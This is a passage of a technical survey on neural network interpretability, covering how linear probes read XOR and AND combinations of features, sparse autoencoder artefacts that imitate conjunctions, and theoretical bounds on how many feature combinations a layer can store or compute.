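Shah had proposed this explanation before Marks ran his experiment. He expected a to be more salient than the XOR, so that an ordinary probe would transfer well. He also predicted that if a researcher first removed the direction for a, as the CCS preprocessing does, the probe could use only the XOR and would score close to 0% on the new texts. The table's first row shows a milder case of this reversal. When noise differs between directions, salience matters relative to noise, so an XOR with low salience and very little noise could still mislead a probe.

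*Compressed Computation* (2025) found that both the input features and their XORs could be read from the neurons of a toy network trained to compute ANDs. As expected, reading an XOR used larger weights than reading a single feature. The reported weights were about 2.4 times as large overall. Researchers usually penalize large weights when they train a probe, which favors the single feature.

The calculation so far involves only one feature that is constant in training. In the earlier case, 30 features are always false in training. Suppose one of them becomes true in the new data and all directions are equally salient. If the model has only pairwise XORs, 31 directions predict the training labels, so the gap is 31. Only one of these directions reverses in the new data, so the gap falls to 29 and the probe is barely affected. Each further feature that changes lowers the gap by another 2.

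If the model has XORs of all orders, 2^30 directions predict the training labels. Exactly half of them involve the feature that changed, so those reverse and the gap falls to zero. If the feature *a* is ten times as salient as each XOR, the gap on the new data is still only 99, while the noise from more than a billion directions adds up. With the same noise as in the table, the probe scores 50.2%. This case is idealized, because no real layer has enough dimensions for that many perpendicular directions. Still, it shows that Marks's prediction of complete failure after even a small change depends on the closure premise.

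Marks observed that probes often transfer considerably to new data and get gradually worse as the new data differ more from the training data. The calculation predicts this pattern for pairwise XORs. The pattern is hard to reconcile with XORs of all orders at roughly equal strength, so the success of ordinary probes is indirect evidence that high-order XORs are missing or extremely weak.

Marks and Shah disagreed about how new the problem was. Shah saw it as an ordinary case of correlated features: a and a XOR b were correlated in the training data, and machine-learning systems often learn the wrong one of two such features. Marks agreed with this description but thought the usual remedy, adding texts in which the misleading feature varies, would not work for arbitrary boolean functions. Shah expected most of these XORs to be too weak to cause problems.

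### Truth and negation

In Marks's own data, a truth probe trained on "Alice" statements also worked on "Bob" statements, but one trained on statements without "not" did much worse on negated ones.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained this failure with two directions. They code truth as τ = 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and polarity as p = 1 for statements without "not" and −1 for negated ones. They then approximate each activation vector as

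activation vector ≈ μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

where μ is the average for statements of the same topic and polarity. The direction t_G points from false to true for both kinds of statement. The direction t_P points from false to true for ordinary statements and from true to false for negated ones. With values of 1 and −1, multiplication does the work of XOR, because τp is −1 exactly when one of the two factors is −1. So t_P carries the XOR of truth and negation, which is the fact of whether the claim would be correct without its "not".

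The truth-related part of the formula is τ(t_G + t_P) for ordinary statements and τ(t_G − t_P) for negated ones. A probe trained only on ordinary statements therefore learns roughly t_G + t_P. If the two directions are perpendicular, the probe's gap shrinks from |t_G|² + |t_P|² on ordinary statements to |t_G|² − |t_P|² on negated ones. This is the previous calculation, with r as the ratio of the two lengths. A probe that fails on negated statements therefore suggests that this XOR is nearly as salient as truth.

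Measurements in LLaMA3-8B fit this account. Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions from five of six topics and tested them on the sixth. They scored each direction by the chance that a random true statement lies further along it than a random false one. The score for t_G was close to 1 for both ordinary and negated statements. The score for t_P was close to 1 for ordinary statements and close to 0 for negated ones, so t_P separated true from false well in both cases but in opposite order. Two principal components, which closely matched t_G and t_P, accounted for over 60% of the variation in the averages for true and false statements, but only about 10% of the variation in the raw activations. The same pattern appeared in Gemma, LLaMA and Mistral models with 7 to 27 billion parameters.

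A model needs this XOR to judge whether a negated statement is true, whereas the XOR of "Alice" and "not" has no evident use. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) give a reason why predicting text would require such judgments. If true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, a model that separates true from false can predict later words better. Their one-layer toy model first memorized facts and only much later learned a direction for truth, which then lowered the loss.

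Bürger and colleagues showed that the XOR is readable, but they did not alter either direction to see how the model's outputs changed, so we don't know from their work whether later layers use it. Even so, the contrast with "Alice" fits Shah's expectation that useful XORs are about as salient as basic features and that other XORs are much less salient. The work also shows that adding the right data can fix a particular failure, since probes trained on both ordinary and negated statements reached about 94% accuracy on topics absent from their training data.

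### XORs of three features

Shah's claim that XORs weaken as their order increases should be tested by directly comparing two-way and three-way XORs in the same model. No known published study has made this comparison in a large language model or repeated Marks's experiment on a newer one.

Marks's probes could read "Alice XOR true". Truth is itself the XOR of "not" and "the city is in that country", so the probes read a three-way XOR of these simpler features. But truth is useful for a model to compute as a feature in its own right, and "Alice XOR true" then takes only one more XOR. The result would support the closure premise only if truth were merely a combination of simpler features, and its salience suggests that it is a feature in its own right.

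The principal components in *Truth is Universal* give a rough upper limit on how salient these XORs are. When Bürger and colleagues added German translations of the statements, a strong XOR of truth and language, or of truth, negation and language, would have appeared as an additional component. Neither did, since two components were still enough. This fits the idea that arbitrary XORs of two or three features are not very salient in models. Faint ones could still exist, because the XOR of "Alice" and "not" was also faint, yet Marks's probes could read it almost perfectly.

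The known cases are also too few to generalize from with confidence. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) warns that evidence of a linear direction for one feature does not justify assuming that another feature has one. This matters more for XORs, because researchers have tested only a handful of pairs, most of them involving single words in short, artificial texts.

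## Conjunctions in trained models and the artefacts that imitate them

Testing chosen pairs of features, as Marks did with his XOR probes, cannot show how many combinations a model represents. Another approach is to use a sparse autoencoder to list everything a layer represents, then look for combinations in the list. Many of the entries look like conjunctions, but some of these come from the autoencoder and not from the network.

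### How a sparse autoencoder lists features

A sparse autoencoder works in two steps. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a long list of numbers f, one for each entry in a dictionary. Its decoder multiplies each number by the direction of that entry and adds up the results to reconstruct x:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

In the classic version, training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

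The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ, which pushes most of the numbers to zero. Each direction has length 1 because the autoencoder could otherwise lower the penalty by using longer directions and smaller numbers. Some newer versions replace the penalty with a limit on how many of the numbers can be nonzero at once.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) used eight such dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 small, a language model with 768 activations per layer. The dictionaries had between 768 and 98,304 entries, but an average of only 35 to 44 were active per token (a word or part of a word). To interpret an entry, researchers collect the texts on which it is most active and describe what they have in common, or ask a language model to do so.

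### Entries that look like conjunctions

*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) points to a dictionary that had one entry for English prepositions in scientific or statistical contexts and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry, but no general entry for prepositions. Each of these two entries looks like the AND of a part of speech and a topic.

To look for such structure systematically, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder, a meta-SAE, to reconstruct the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 entries from a smaller set of 2,304 parts. It used four parts per direction on average. The entry for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with E. The parts for rugby included sports, Ireland and words starting with R. Given only descriptions of an entry's parts,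 GPT-4o-mini picked the right entry from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

There are about 1.2 trillion ways to choose four parts out of 2,304. Even if every entry were a genuine conjunction of four parts, the dictionary would contain about one in 24 million of the possible ones. This ratio depends on the size of the dictionary, which the researchers chose, so it is not a measurement of the network. A dictionary can also miss conjunctions that the network represents. Wattenberg and Viégas give the example of "inspiring architecture", which may be too rare in the training text to get an entry even if "inspiring" and "architecture" both have one.

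*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) examines the ANDs of dictionary entries by collecting the tokens on which two entries are both active. For most pairs, these tokens were the most typical examples of both entries, so the AND added little. In 7 of 37 cases, the shared tokens formed a clear concept although a language model could find nothing in common between the two entries. In 6 of 120 cases, the shared tokens had no describable pattern, even for entries that were active together 18 times as often as chance.

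### Why one entry is cheaper than two

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses "red triangle" as an example of a dictionary entry that the sparsity penalty can create by itself. If a network stores only "red" and "triangle", as perpendicular unit vectors r and t, its activation vector for a red triangle is r + t. A dictionary can reconstruct this vector exactly in two ways.

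| Dictionary | Active entries | Numbers | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| "red" and "triangle" | 2 | 1 and 1 | 2λ |
| "red triangle", with direction (r + t)/√2 | 1 | √2 | 1.41λ |

The single entry lowers the penalty by 29% if the penalty adds up the entries' values, and by half if it counts active entries. Training with the summed penalty also shrinks the values slightly, but for small λ the single entry still does better.

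The network has stored only the two features, and the encoder can compute this AND from them as ReLU(√2(red + triangle − 1)), which is √2 for a red triangle and 0 for a red square or a blue triangle.

The effect can occur even when color and shape are uncorrelated. In an example from Leask and colleagues, every object has one of three colors and one of three shapes. A dictionary with six entries, one for each color and shape, describes each object with two active entries. A dictionary with nine entries can have one for each colored shape, so only one entry is active per object. If the dictionary is large enough, the autoencoder's sparsity penalty therefore favors the nine conjunctions over the six features that the network stores.

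The reward is much smaller for rare features that often occur alone. If "red" and "triangle" are independent and each true on 1% of inputs, the dictionary still needs an entry for each. A third entry for "red triangle" helps on only one input in 10,000 and lowers the penalty from these features by about 0.3%. An entry for a feature the dictionary lacks would usually help more. The artefact should therefore mostly produce conjunctions that are common in text. These are also the conjunctions that would be most useful for a network to compute, so finding them in a dictionary is only weak evidence of whether the network computes them or they are artefacts.

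Demonstrating the artefact requires data whose basic features are beyond dispute, which is harder to construct than it sounds. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Composed Features in Small Toy Models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) built artificial data from sets of features to see whether an autoencoder would learn the sets instead of the individual features. In the comments on their post, a reader argued that the supposed combinations in the first dataset were its true features, and the author who replied agreed.

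### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting occurs when a larger dictionary replaces a general entry with several specific ones. For example, separate entries for commas, periods and question marks may replace a single entry for punctuation. The specific entries may reflect distinctions that the network makes, but the training objective can also reward splitting when the data has no finer structure. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment with data from two clusters in 100 dimensions. A dictionary with 1,000 randomly constructed entries achieved a lower total loss than the best two-entry dictionary, for penalty weights up to about 7.

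Absorption keeps the general entry but switches it off whenever a more specific entry is active. For example, the general feature could be "starts with S" and the specific one "is the word short", which implies the first. Suppose 9% of tokens start with S but are not "short", and 1% are "short". With one entry per feature, the average penalty is 0.09λ + 2 × 0.01λ = 0.11λ. The autoencoder can instead add the direction for "starts with S" to the entry for "short" and switch off the general entry on that word. The reconstruction is still exact, and the penalty falls to about 0.104λ.

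In a dictionary for the language model Gemma-2-2B, an entry for words beginning with S did not activate on "short". The entry therefore means "starts with S and is not short", and this conjunction with a negated feature exists only in the dictionary. Across many dictionaries, the average rate of this effect, called absorption, reached about 35% and rose with dictionary size and sparsity, although the exact rates depend on thresholds that the researchers set by hand.

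Smaller dictionaries avoid some of this but introduce another problem. A dictionary with fewer entries than the network has features can lower its reconstruction error by merging correlated features into one entry, which researchers call hedging. The merged entry can also look like a combination.

### Different dictionaries for the same network

If dictionaries listed the network's own units, a larger dictionary would keep the entries of a smaller one and add any that were missing. Leask and colleagues tested this by moving entries between dictionaries, a method they call stitching. In a dictionary of 1,536 entries, 657 had no close counterpart in the dictionary of 768. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding such entries to the smaller dictionary generally improved its reconstructions, so it had missed information.

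Most of the other entries made the reconstruction worse when added, because they duplicated information already there. They helped only when they replaced their counterparts in the smaller dictionary. Some resembled several of that dictionary's entries at once, as a "blue square" entry would resemble both "blue" and "square". Leask and colleagues concluded that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features.

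Chance differences between training runs do not explain this result. In two dictionaries of 3,072 entries trained from different random starting points, 94% of the entries in the first had a close match in the second. The result is also compatible with the matches that Peng and colleagues found across dictionary sizes, because entries can remain as a dictionary grows while combinations of them also appear.

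The meta-SAE does not show whether those combinations belong to the network. Shi and colleagues point out that it reconstructs only the dictionary's directions, without testing activations or behavior. It also explained just 55% of the variation in these directions. If the network had a third direction c for "red triangle", equally strong and perpendicular to the others, the entry would point along r + t + c, and the parts "red" and "triangle" would account for two-thirds of its squared length. Both explanations therefore predict a partial breakdown into familiar parts.

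The training objective also affects which entries a dictionary contains. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, trained two autoencoders together and penalized the first for directions that the second could easily rebuild from shared parts. For GPT-2 large, the penalty lowered the average correlation between entries' activity by 7.5%. The ordinary dictionary had one entry for "too", while the penalized one had separate entries for its senses in "too hot" and "me too". A score for how well descriptions predict an entry's activity rose from 0.230 to 0.248 on a scale from −1 to 1, but only 51.6% of matched entries improved, and reconstruction error rose by 9.3%. Results for the larger Gemma 2 9B were less conclusive. The gains are modest, but the network was the same in both cases, so the number of composite entries depends partly on how researchers train the dictionary.

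### Accurate probes on random networks

Probes have no sparsity penalty, but an accurate probe can also mislead us about what a network has learned. In a network with random weights, each neuron responds to a different mixture of the input's properties. With enough neurons, a weighted sum of their outputs can approximate almost any smooth function of those properties. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, tested how much this matters at realistic sizes.

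They first used a simulation in which the input encoded the two coordinates of a point in a square. An untrained network needed only about 100 activations for a linear probe to recover the coordinates almost perfectly. To distinguish such a network from one that organizes its activations around the coordinates, they proposed three diagnostics:

- Reverse predictivity tries to predict the activations from the properties. It measures the share of the activations' variance that a linear function of the properties explains.
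- Spectral concentration measures whether the directions along which the activations vary most are linear functions of the properties.
- Transfer measures whether a probe trained under one condition works under another.

In a simulation with 1,024 activations, the properties explained 99% of the variance in a network trained with a penalty on large weights, 78% in one trained without it and about 20% in the random network. Probes were almost perfectly accurate on all three.

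Kutluozen and colleagues then examined DINOv3, a vision model, using drawings of four people and two animals in two visual styles. They probed for the figures' positions and compared the trained model with an untrained model of the same architecture.

| Measure | Trained | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in positions that the probe predicts | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Share of activation variance that positions explain | 0.18 | 0.02 |
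| Probe's correlation with positions, same style | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Probe's correlation with positions, new style | 0.65 | 0.23 |

The first two rows use the model's summary vector for the image, and the last two use an average over parts of the image. With a better-tuned probe, the random network's score in the first row rises to 0.66, so much of what a probe reads can be present without training. Training shows a clearer advantage in the second row. For one of the styles, the positions in the trained model explained 35% of the most that 12 coordinates could explain, compared with 5% in the random model. The trained model also concentrated this information in fewer directions: 17 principal components held 90% of it, compared with 55 to 59 in random networks.

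On photographs of faces, training increased the share of variance that positions explain in all six vision transformers tested. The share was 28% to 36% of the possible maximum in trained models and 7% to 11% in randomly initialized ones. On two standard sets of artificial images, training made probes more accurate but lowered this share. Within the DINOv3 family, probes were more accurate on larger models, but positions explained a smaller share of the variance. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much of the variance a property explains.

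The study did not test language models or conjunctions, and two of its diagnostics work poorly for rare conjunctions. If two independent features are each true on 1% of inputs, their AND is true on 0.01% and has about 1/99 of the variance of either feature. Even a network that stored the AND as strongly as the features would score low on reverse predictivity. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that their variance-based measures underrate sparse and superposed features. Transfer tests and comparisons with random weights, such as Marks's shuffled network, are more useful for conjunctions.

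### Testing for a stored conjunction

A direct test asks whether the activations contain anything beyond the sum of the two features. Let x₁₁ be the average activation vector when a and b are both true, x₁₀ and x₀₁ the averages when only a or only b is true, and x₀₀ the average when neither is. The quantity to compute is

x₁₁ − x₁₀ − x₀₁ + x₀₀

If the layer only adds a direction for each feature, everything cancels to zero. If it also writes a third direction when both features are true, that direction remains. For "first name Michael" and "last name Jordan", the comparison texts should use people the model does not know, because Michael Phelps may have a direction of his own.

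A remainder shows that the layer holds more than a sum, but researchers have to remove it to find out whether the model uses it. Suppose that "Michael" alone raises the model's score for "basketball" by 1, "Jordan" alone raises it by 2, and the full name raises it by 9, which is 6 more than the separate effects combined. This excess does not prove that the layer stores the conjunction, since a later neuron could compute it from the separate features for the two names. If the excess disappears when researchers remove the remainder from this layer, later layers depend on the stored conjunction. If the excess stays at 6, later layers can produce it without the remainder.

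Adding a dictionary entry to the activations is a weaker test. The direction for "red triangle" in the earlier example is r + t, scaled to length 1. Adding it makes the network behave as if the input contained something red and something triangular, whether or not the network stores the conjunction. A failed intervention can also mislead. Wattenberg and Viégas imagine a layer that copies information about the previous word to the current one along new directions. "Toxic" then has one direction for the current word and another for the previous word. A probe may find only one of them, and removing that one leaves the other to influence the output. The two directions would also appear in a dictionary as separate entries, resembling conjunctions of "toxic" with a position.

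These tests need random controls, because convincing descriptions are easy to produce. Shi and colleagues report a study of the language model BERT in which people looked for patterns in the sentences that most activated a given direction. They found patterns for 80% of the model's own coordinates, 82% of random directions and only 14% of random sets of sentences. In another study, dictionaries whose directions or encoders stayed at or near their random starting values scored 0.87 on how well descriptions predicted their activity, and fully trained dictionaries scored 0.90. A clear label such as "prepositions in discussions of poetry" is therefore weak evidence that the network has that unit.

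Controls are more informative when researchers know what the network should represent. In a model trained on chess moves, they could check whether dictionary entries matched properties of the board, such as which piece is on which square. The best dictionaries scored 0.48 on this test, compared with 0.11 for dictionaries trained on a network with random weights. However, a probe on the random network still reached 0.89 for the right to castle, which correlates with the number of moves played.

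Researchers applied this kind of intervention to the "short" entry in Gemma-2-2B, which combined a specific word with "starts with S". When they switched it off, the model's score for the correct first letter fell by more than 6 relative to the average wrong letter. No other entry changed this difference by as much as 0.5. They then removed only the part of the entry's direction that matched a probe for "starts with S", and the effect disappeared. The entry's effect on spelling came from the basic feature it contained, and the rest of its direction had no detectable effect. The experiment covers only one entry in one dictionary, but it shows that an apparent combination can have a large causal effect that comes entirely from one of its parts.

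## How many combinations a network of a given size can hold

A layer's width limits how many combinations a linear probe can read from it, however well training arranges the activations. The limit is severe for XORs of every order and much looser for pairs. It also depends on whether the layer only stores the combinations or the network must also compute them.

### Reading every XOR on every input

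Consider a table with a row for each of the 2^N possible inputs and a column for each selection of the N basic features. An entry is −1 if an odd number of the selected features are true on that input, and +1 otherwise. This table is a Hadamard matrix. For two features it looks like this:

| Input (a, b) | Nothing selected | a | b | a XOR b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| (1, 0) | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
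| (0, 1) | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| (1, 1) | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

To make every XOR readable, a layer must place the inputs as points so that, for each column, a flat boundary separates the +1 rows from the −1 rows. *Sign-Rank of k-Hamming Distance is Constant* (2025) defines a table's sign-rank as the smallest dimension that allows this with boundaries through the origin. A probe's threshold can shift the boundary away from the origin, which helps no more than one extra dimension would. A layer of width d can therefore make every column of a table readable only if the table's sign-rank is at most d + 1.

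The number of columns does not determine how many combinations a network can hold. Lines can split 2^N points in a plane in up to 4^N − 2^N + 2 ways (14 for two features), far more than the 2^N columns. Some exponentially large families of combinations also fit in a plane. If the inputs are points on a circle, a line can cut off any one of them, so a probe can read any of the 2^N conjunctions that specify a value for every feature. But with 30 features and evenly spaced points, the line must pass within about 10^−17 of the circle's radius of the point it cuts off.

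There is no such shortcut for XORs. In 2002, Forster proved that the Hadamard matrix has a sign-rank of at least 2^(N/2). According to *Lower Bounds for Approximate Sign Rank* (2026), this was the first proof that the sign-rank of an explicitly described table grows as a power of the table's size.

The proof estimates the average margin in two ways. Each input has a vector u and each probe has a vector w, all of length 1 in k dimensions. The margin for an input and an XOR is u·w times the table entry, so it is positive when the probe is right. Suppose every margin is positive.

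Forster's lemma, which *Sign rank versus VC dimension* (2015) uses in its version of the proof, states that a linear change of coordinates can spread the input vectors evenly over all directions. If the probes change to match, their answers stay the same. The average of (u·w)² over the inputs is then exactly 1/k for every probe. Since u·w lies between −1 and 1, each positive margin is at least as large as its own square, so the average margin must be at least 1/k.

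The average margin also cannot exceed 1/√(2^N). For a given XOR, the best w points along the sum of the input vectors, each multiplied by its table entry. The average margin grows with the length of this sum. But any two rows of the table agree in exactly half of the columns, so the cross terms between different inputs cancel when the squared lengths are added over all columns. The typical length is therefore only √(2^N), compared with 2^N if all the vectors lined up.

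Together, the two estimates give k ≥ 2^(N/2). *UPP^cc is Not Closed Under Intersection* (2026) states a general form of the theorem, in which the dimension is at least one divided by the largest average margin any arrangement can reach.

LLaMA-2-13B has a width of 5,120, so the sign-rank can be at most 5,121. Making all XORs readable requires a sign-rank of at least 2^12 = 4,096 for 24 features and about 5,793 for 25, so a layer of this model can do it for at most 24 features. Doubling the width would raise that limit only to 26, and 1,000 features would need at least about 3 × 10^150 dimensions. Marks's example of 30 features with all their XORs would need at least 32,767 dimensions, so his closure premise cannot hold exactly in this model for 30 features that occur in every combination.

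The true limit is at least 15 and may be lower than 24. For two features a and b, three of the four possible inputs can be placed at the corners of a triangle and the fourth inside it. A line can then separate any two of these points from the other two, so two coordinates are enough to read a, b and a XOR b. Adding a constant makes three coordinates per pair of features. Fifteen features form seven pairs and one single feature, which needs two coordinates. Multiplying one coordinate from each group, in every possible combination, gives a layer with 3^7 × 2 = 4,374 coordinates. A probe on this layer can output the product of the groups' probe outputs, and the sign of that product gives the XOR across the groups.

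### Sparse inputs and tolerated errors

Forster's bound assumes that all 2^N inputs occur and that the probes never make a mistake. The first is easy to relax because the upper bound on the margin holds for any set of rows. If only P different patterns of feature values occur, the sign-rank is at least √P. LLaMA-2-13B could therefore make all XORs exactly readable only if at most 5,121², or about 26 million, patterns occur.

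Sparsity can bring the number of patterns below this limit. If at most two of 1,000 features can be true at once, there are 500,501 patterns and the bound is only 708. Allowing three raises the number of patterns to about 167 million and the bound to 12,910, which is more than the model's width.

High-order XORs are easy to compute when inputs are very sparse. If at most two features are true at once, the XOR of any selection of features equals the sum of the selected features minus twice the sum of their pairwise ANDs. A layer with 5,050 coordinates, one for each of 100 features and each of their 4,950 pairwise ANDs, would therefore make all 2^100 XORs readable as weighted sums.

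Tolerating errors also weakens the bound. Kamath, Montasser and Srebro's *Approximate is Good Enough* (2020) studies probabilistic versions of this kind of dimension count. *Lower Bounds for Approximate Sign Rank* proves that if a fraction ε of the table's entries may be wrong, the required dimension is at most N raised to a power on the order of √N log(1/ε), which is far below 2^(N/2) for large N.

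The reason is that an XOR depends only on how many of the selected features are true. For a random input and a random selection from 1,000 features, this number averages 250 and lies between 224 and 276 about 95% of the time. A polynomial of degree 52 can switch sign at each step across those 53 values, and a probe can compute it from conjunctions of up to 52 features. This takes between 10^87 and 10^88 coordinates, far fewer than 10^150 but still too many for any real layer.

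A better arrangement might need far fewer. When errors are allowed, the proven lower bound grows only in proportion to N, so the theory does not rule out a layer of realistic width that makes all XORs readable with, say, 95% accuracy. The firm limit of 24 features applies only when the XORs must be exactly readable.

Even if 24 features and all their XORs fit exactly into LLaMA-2-13B's 5,120 dimensions, noise would make them hard to read accurately. For activation vectors of length 1, the probes' average margin would be at most about 0.0005. Random noise of length 0.1, spread evenly across the dimensions, would keep the probes' average accuracy below 64%.

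### Storing sparse combinations

Conjunctions are easier to store than XORs because few of them are true at once. On an input with five true features, only 10 pairwise ANDs are true, however many features there are in total, whereas half of the 2^N possible XORs of N features are true on any input with at least one true feature. A layer can therefore store many ANDs along overlapping directions, and a probe can combine them with the basic features to obtain pairwise XORs.

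Garg and colleagues calculated how many features a layer can store in this way. They consider m features, of which at most s are true at once, and require a linear readout to recover every feature with an error below ε on every such input. For a fixed ε, a width on the order of s² log m is enough. They draw a random direction for each feature and make the layer wide enough that any two directions overlap by less than ε/s, so the interference from s true features adds up to less than ε. Since the width grows only with the logarithm of m, a layer can store exponentially many features if few are true at once.

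They also proved that the width must be at least on the order of (s²/log s) log(m/s), so no choice of directions and probes can do much better. The proof starts from a table of how strongly each probe responds to each feature, which has rank at most d in a layer of width d. Alon proved that a table with ones on its diagonal and small numbers elsewhere must have high rank. If the layer is too narrow, every large group of features therefore contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/s.

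Turán's theorem on graphs then implies that some probe responds this strongly to at least 2s other features. At least s of these responses have the same sign, so the errors add up to more than ε on an input where those s features are true. Garg and colleagues extended the bound to yes-or-no features and found that adding a threshold and an activation function to the probe does not help much.

A nonlinear decoder needs a width of only about s log(m/s), according to older results from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements. But such a decoder must solve an optimization problem for each input, whereas a neuron in the next layer starts with a weighted sum.

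The factor s² arises because the readout must work on every possible input, including those where all the interference adds up in the same direction. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) shows that a width on the order of s log m is enough if the readout only has to work with high probability for any given set of true features. The table applies both guarantees for random directions to a layer of width 5,120, with a permitted error of 1/2 and no noise.

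| Features true at once | Features stored, reliable on every input | Features stored, 99% reliable on a given input |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 × 10^15 | 2 × 10^90 |
| 5 | 360,000 | 2 × 10^53 |
| 10 | 24 | 3 × 10^25 |

The 24 in the last row reflects a weakness of this guarantee, since 5,120 perpendicular directions would store 5,120 features with no interference. But it also shows how quickly the guarantee of exponential storage weakens when the readout must never fail.

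The less strict guarantee allows a network to store many combinations. If five of 1,000 basic features are true at once, the basic features and their pairwise ANDs make 500,500 features, of which 15 are true. For a layer as wide as LLaMA-2-13B's, Vompa's formula puts the chance of any readout error on a given input at about 3 in 10 trillion. The model's layers are therefore wide enough to store every pairwise AND of 1,000 sparse features, if the network has computed them.

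### Why computing takes more room than storing

Adler and Shavit proved that a network needs far more neurons to compute a given number of features than to store them. In their setting, the network receives basic features and must output the ANDs of m chosen pairs. They showed that n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n such ANDs, although the same number can store exponentially many features.

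The bound comes from counting parameters. The architecture is fixed, so the weights alone must determine which AND appears at which output. Even for a fixed set of m pairs, there are m! ways to order the outputs, and any two orderings give different answers on some input. Each ordering therefore needs its own setting of the weights, and distinguishing m! settings takes log₂(m!) bits, or roughly m log₂ m. A network with a fixed number of layers, each with n × n weights of fixed precision, has only on the order of n² bits, so m log₂ m can be at most on the order of n².

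A single 5,120 × 5,120 matrix of 16-bit weights has about 420 million bits, enough to specify the order of about 18 million ANDs, which is roughly the number of pairs among 6,000 features.

The bound keeps the same form if the network makes mistakes. Adler and Shavit imagine that Alice encodes a message as an ordering and sends Bob the matching weights. Bob runs the network on the test inputs to recover the ordering. If the network may err on a fraction ε of these inputs, Alice uses only orderings that differ from each other on more than a fraction 2ε of the inputs, so Bob can still identify the right one. This works like an error-correcting code, and enough orderings remain for the number of bits to grow as m log m.

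Most inputs with two true features may make none of the chosen ANDs true, so a network that always outputs "no" would be right on nearly all of them. Adler and Shavit therefore use m test inputs, each of which makes exactly one of the chosen ANDs true.

They also constructed a network that nearly reaches the bound. It computes any list of m ANDs with on the order of √m log m neurons, using superposition for the inputs and outputs as well. If each feature enters only a few ANDs, the construction works as follows:

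1. It assigns each AND a small random set of neurons, called its output channel.
2. The weights send both features of the pair to that channel. Each neuron there subtracts 1 and applies ReLU, which gives their AND.
3. The next set of weights averages over each channel. Channels overlap, so some neurons also respond to other pairs, but averaging dilutes this stray activity.
4. The network writes the averages into a new compressed code and uses thresholds to remove the remaining noise.

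The result is exact, so another stage of the same kind can use it as input without errors building up. A feature used in many ANDs would activate too many channels at once, so the construction instead gives each such feature one reusable random set of neurons and computes the ANDs where these sets overlap.

The main guarantee covers inputs with at most two true features. For v true features, the width grows by a factor on the order of v2^v log N, so ten true features multiply the width by more than 10,000. The lower bound still holds, because its proof needs only two true features per input.

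### The Universal-AND construction

Hänni and colleagues found a way to make the AND of every pair of features readable with far fewer neurons. Their Universal-AND construction uses one layer, in which no neuron is dedicated to a particular pair.

Each neuron connects to a random subset of the features with a weight of 1. It adds up the connected features, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU, so it is active only when at least two of them are true. To read a AND b, a probe finds all neurons connected to both a and b and averages their outputs. If a and b are both true, all of these neurons are active. If only one of a and b is true, a neuron in this group is active only if it also connects to another true feature.

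For example, a network with 1,000 features, 5,120 neurons and a 15% chance of a connection between any neuron and any feature has about 115 neurons that connect to both a and b. Suppose exactly two features are true on the input, and call any other two features c and e.

| True features | Active neurons among the 115 | Readout for a AND b |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 115 | 1 |
| a and c | about 17 | about 0.15 |
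| c and e | about 3 | about 0.02 |

A threshold of 1/2 separates the first row from the others. The number of active neurons varies by chance, but by standard probability bounds, the risk that a randomly drawn layer misreads any pair on any such input is at most a few in a million. These 5,120 neurons make all 499,500 pairwise ANDs readable, whereas giving each AND its own neuron would take 499,500.

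Interference grows with the number of true features. Hänni and colleagues keep it below a fixed ε by widening the layer, and they make each connection less likely as the width grows. If each feature arrives as a separate input, a width on the order of (log N)^8/ε² is enough. If the inputs are in superposition, the layer receives only approximate values of the features, and the errors add up in every neuron. The width then rises to the order of √N/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. For repeated steps, they alternate these layers with error-correcting layers. With a fixed number of true features, this takes a width on the order of N^(2/3), where N is now the number of features at each step.

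These formulas describe growth but are useless for estimating actual sizes. Shi and colleagues calculate that (log₂ N)^8 is about 25 billion for a million features, and even for the 1,000 features in the example it is close to 100 million.

The construction extends to conjunctions of higher order, but the required width rises steeply. To detect k true features, each neuron subtracts k − 1, and a probe averages the neurons connected to all k. Since few neurons connect to k given features by chance, Hänni and colleagues raise the probability of a connection to (log N)²/d^(1/k). This probability cannot exceed 1, so the width d must be at least (log N)^(2k). With natural logarithms and 1,000 features, that is about 2,300 for pairs, 109,000 for triples and 250 million for conjunctions of five. Each additional feature multiplies the minimum by 48. The formula is generous even for pairs, so the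 exact numbers mean little, but a layer that relies on random overlaps is clearly better suited to low orders.

### Why the two results are compatible

Shi and colleagues point out that universal AND is compatible with Adler and Shavit's bound, despite appearing to violate it, because the two results concern different tasks. Under the bound, computing all N²/2 pairs should take more than N neurons, but universal AND needs only a power of log N for separate inputs.

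In Universal AND, the target is always all pairs, so the weights do not have to specify a list. Adler and Shavit's bound applies to an architecture that must be able to compute any list in any order, and it puts no limit on one particular function. They also analyzed the case in which the order of the outputs does not matter, so the weights need to specify only which m of the possible pairs to compute. When m includes all pairs, there is only one choice, and this argument no longer shows that any parameters are needed.

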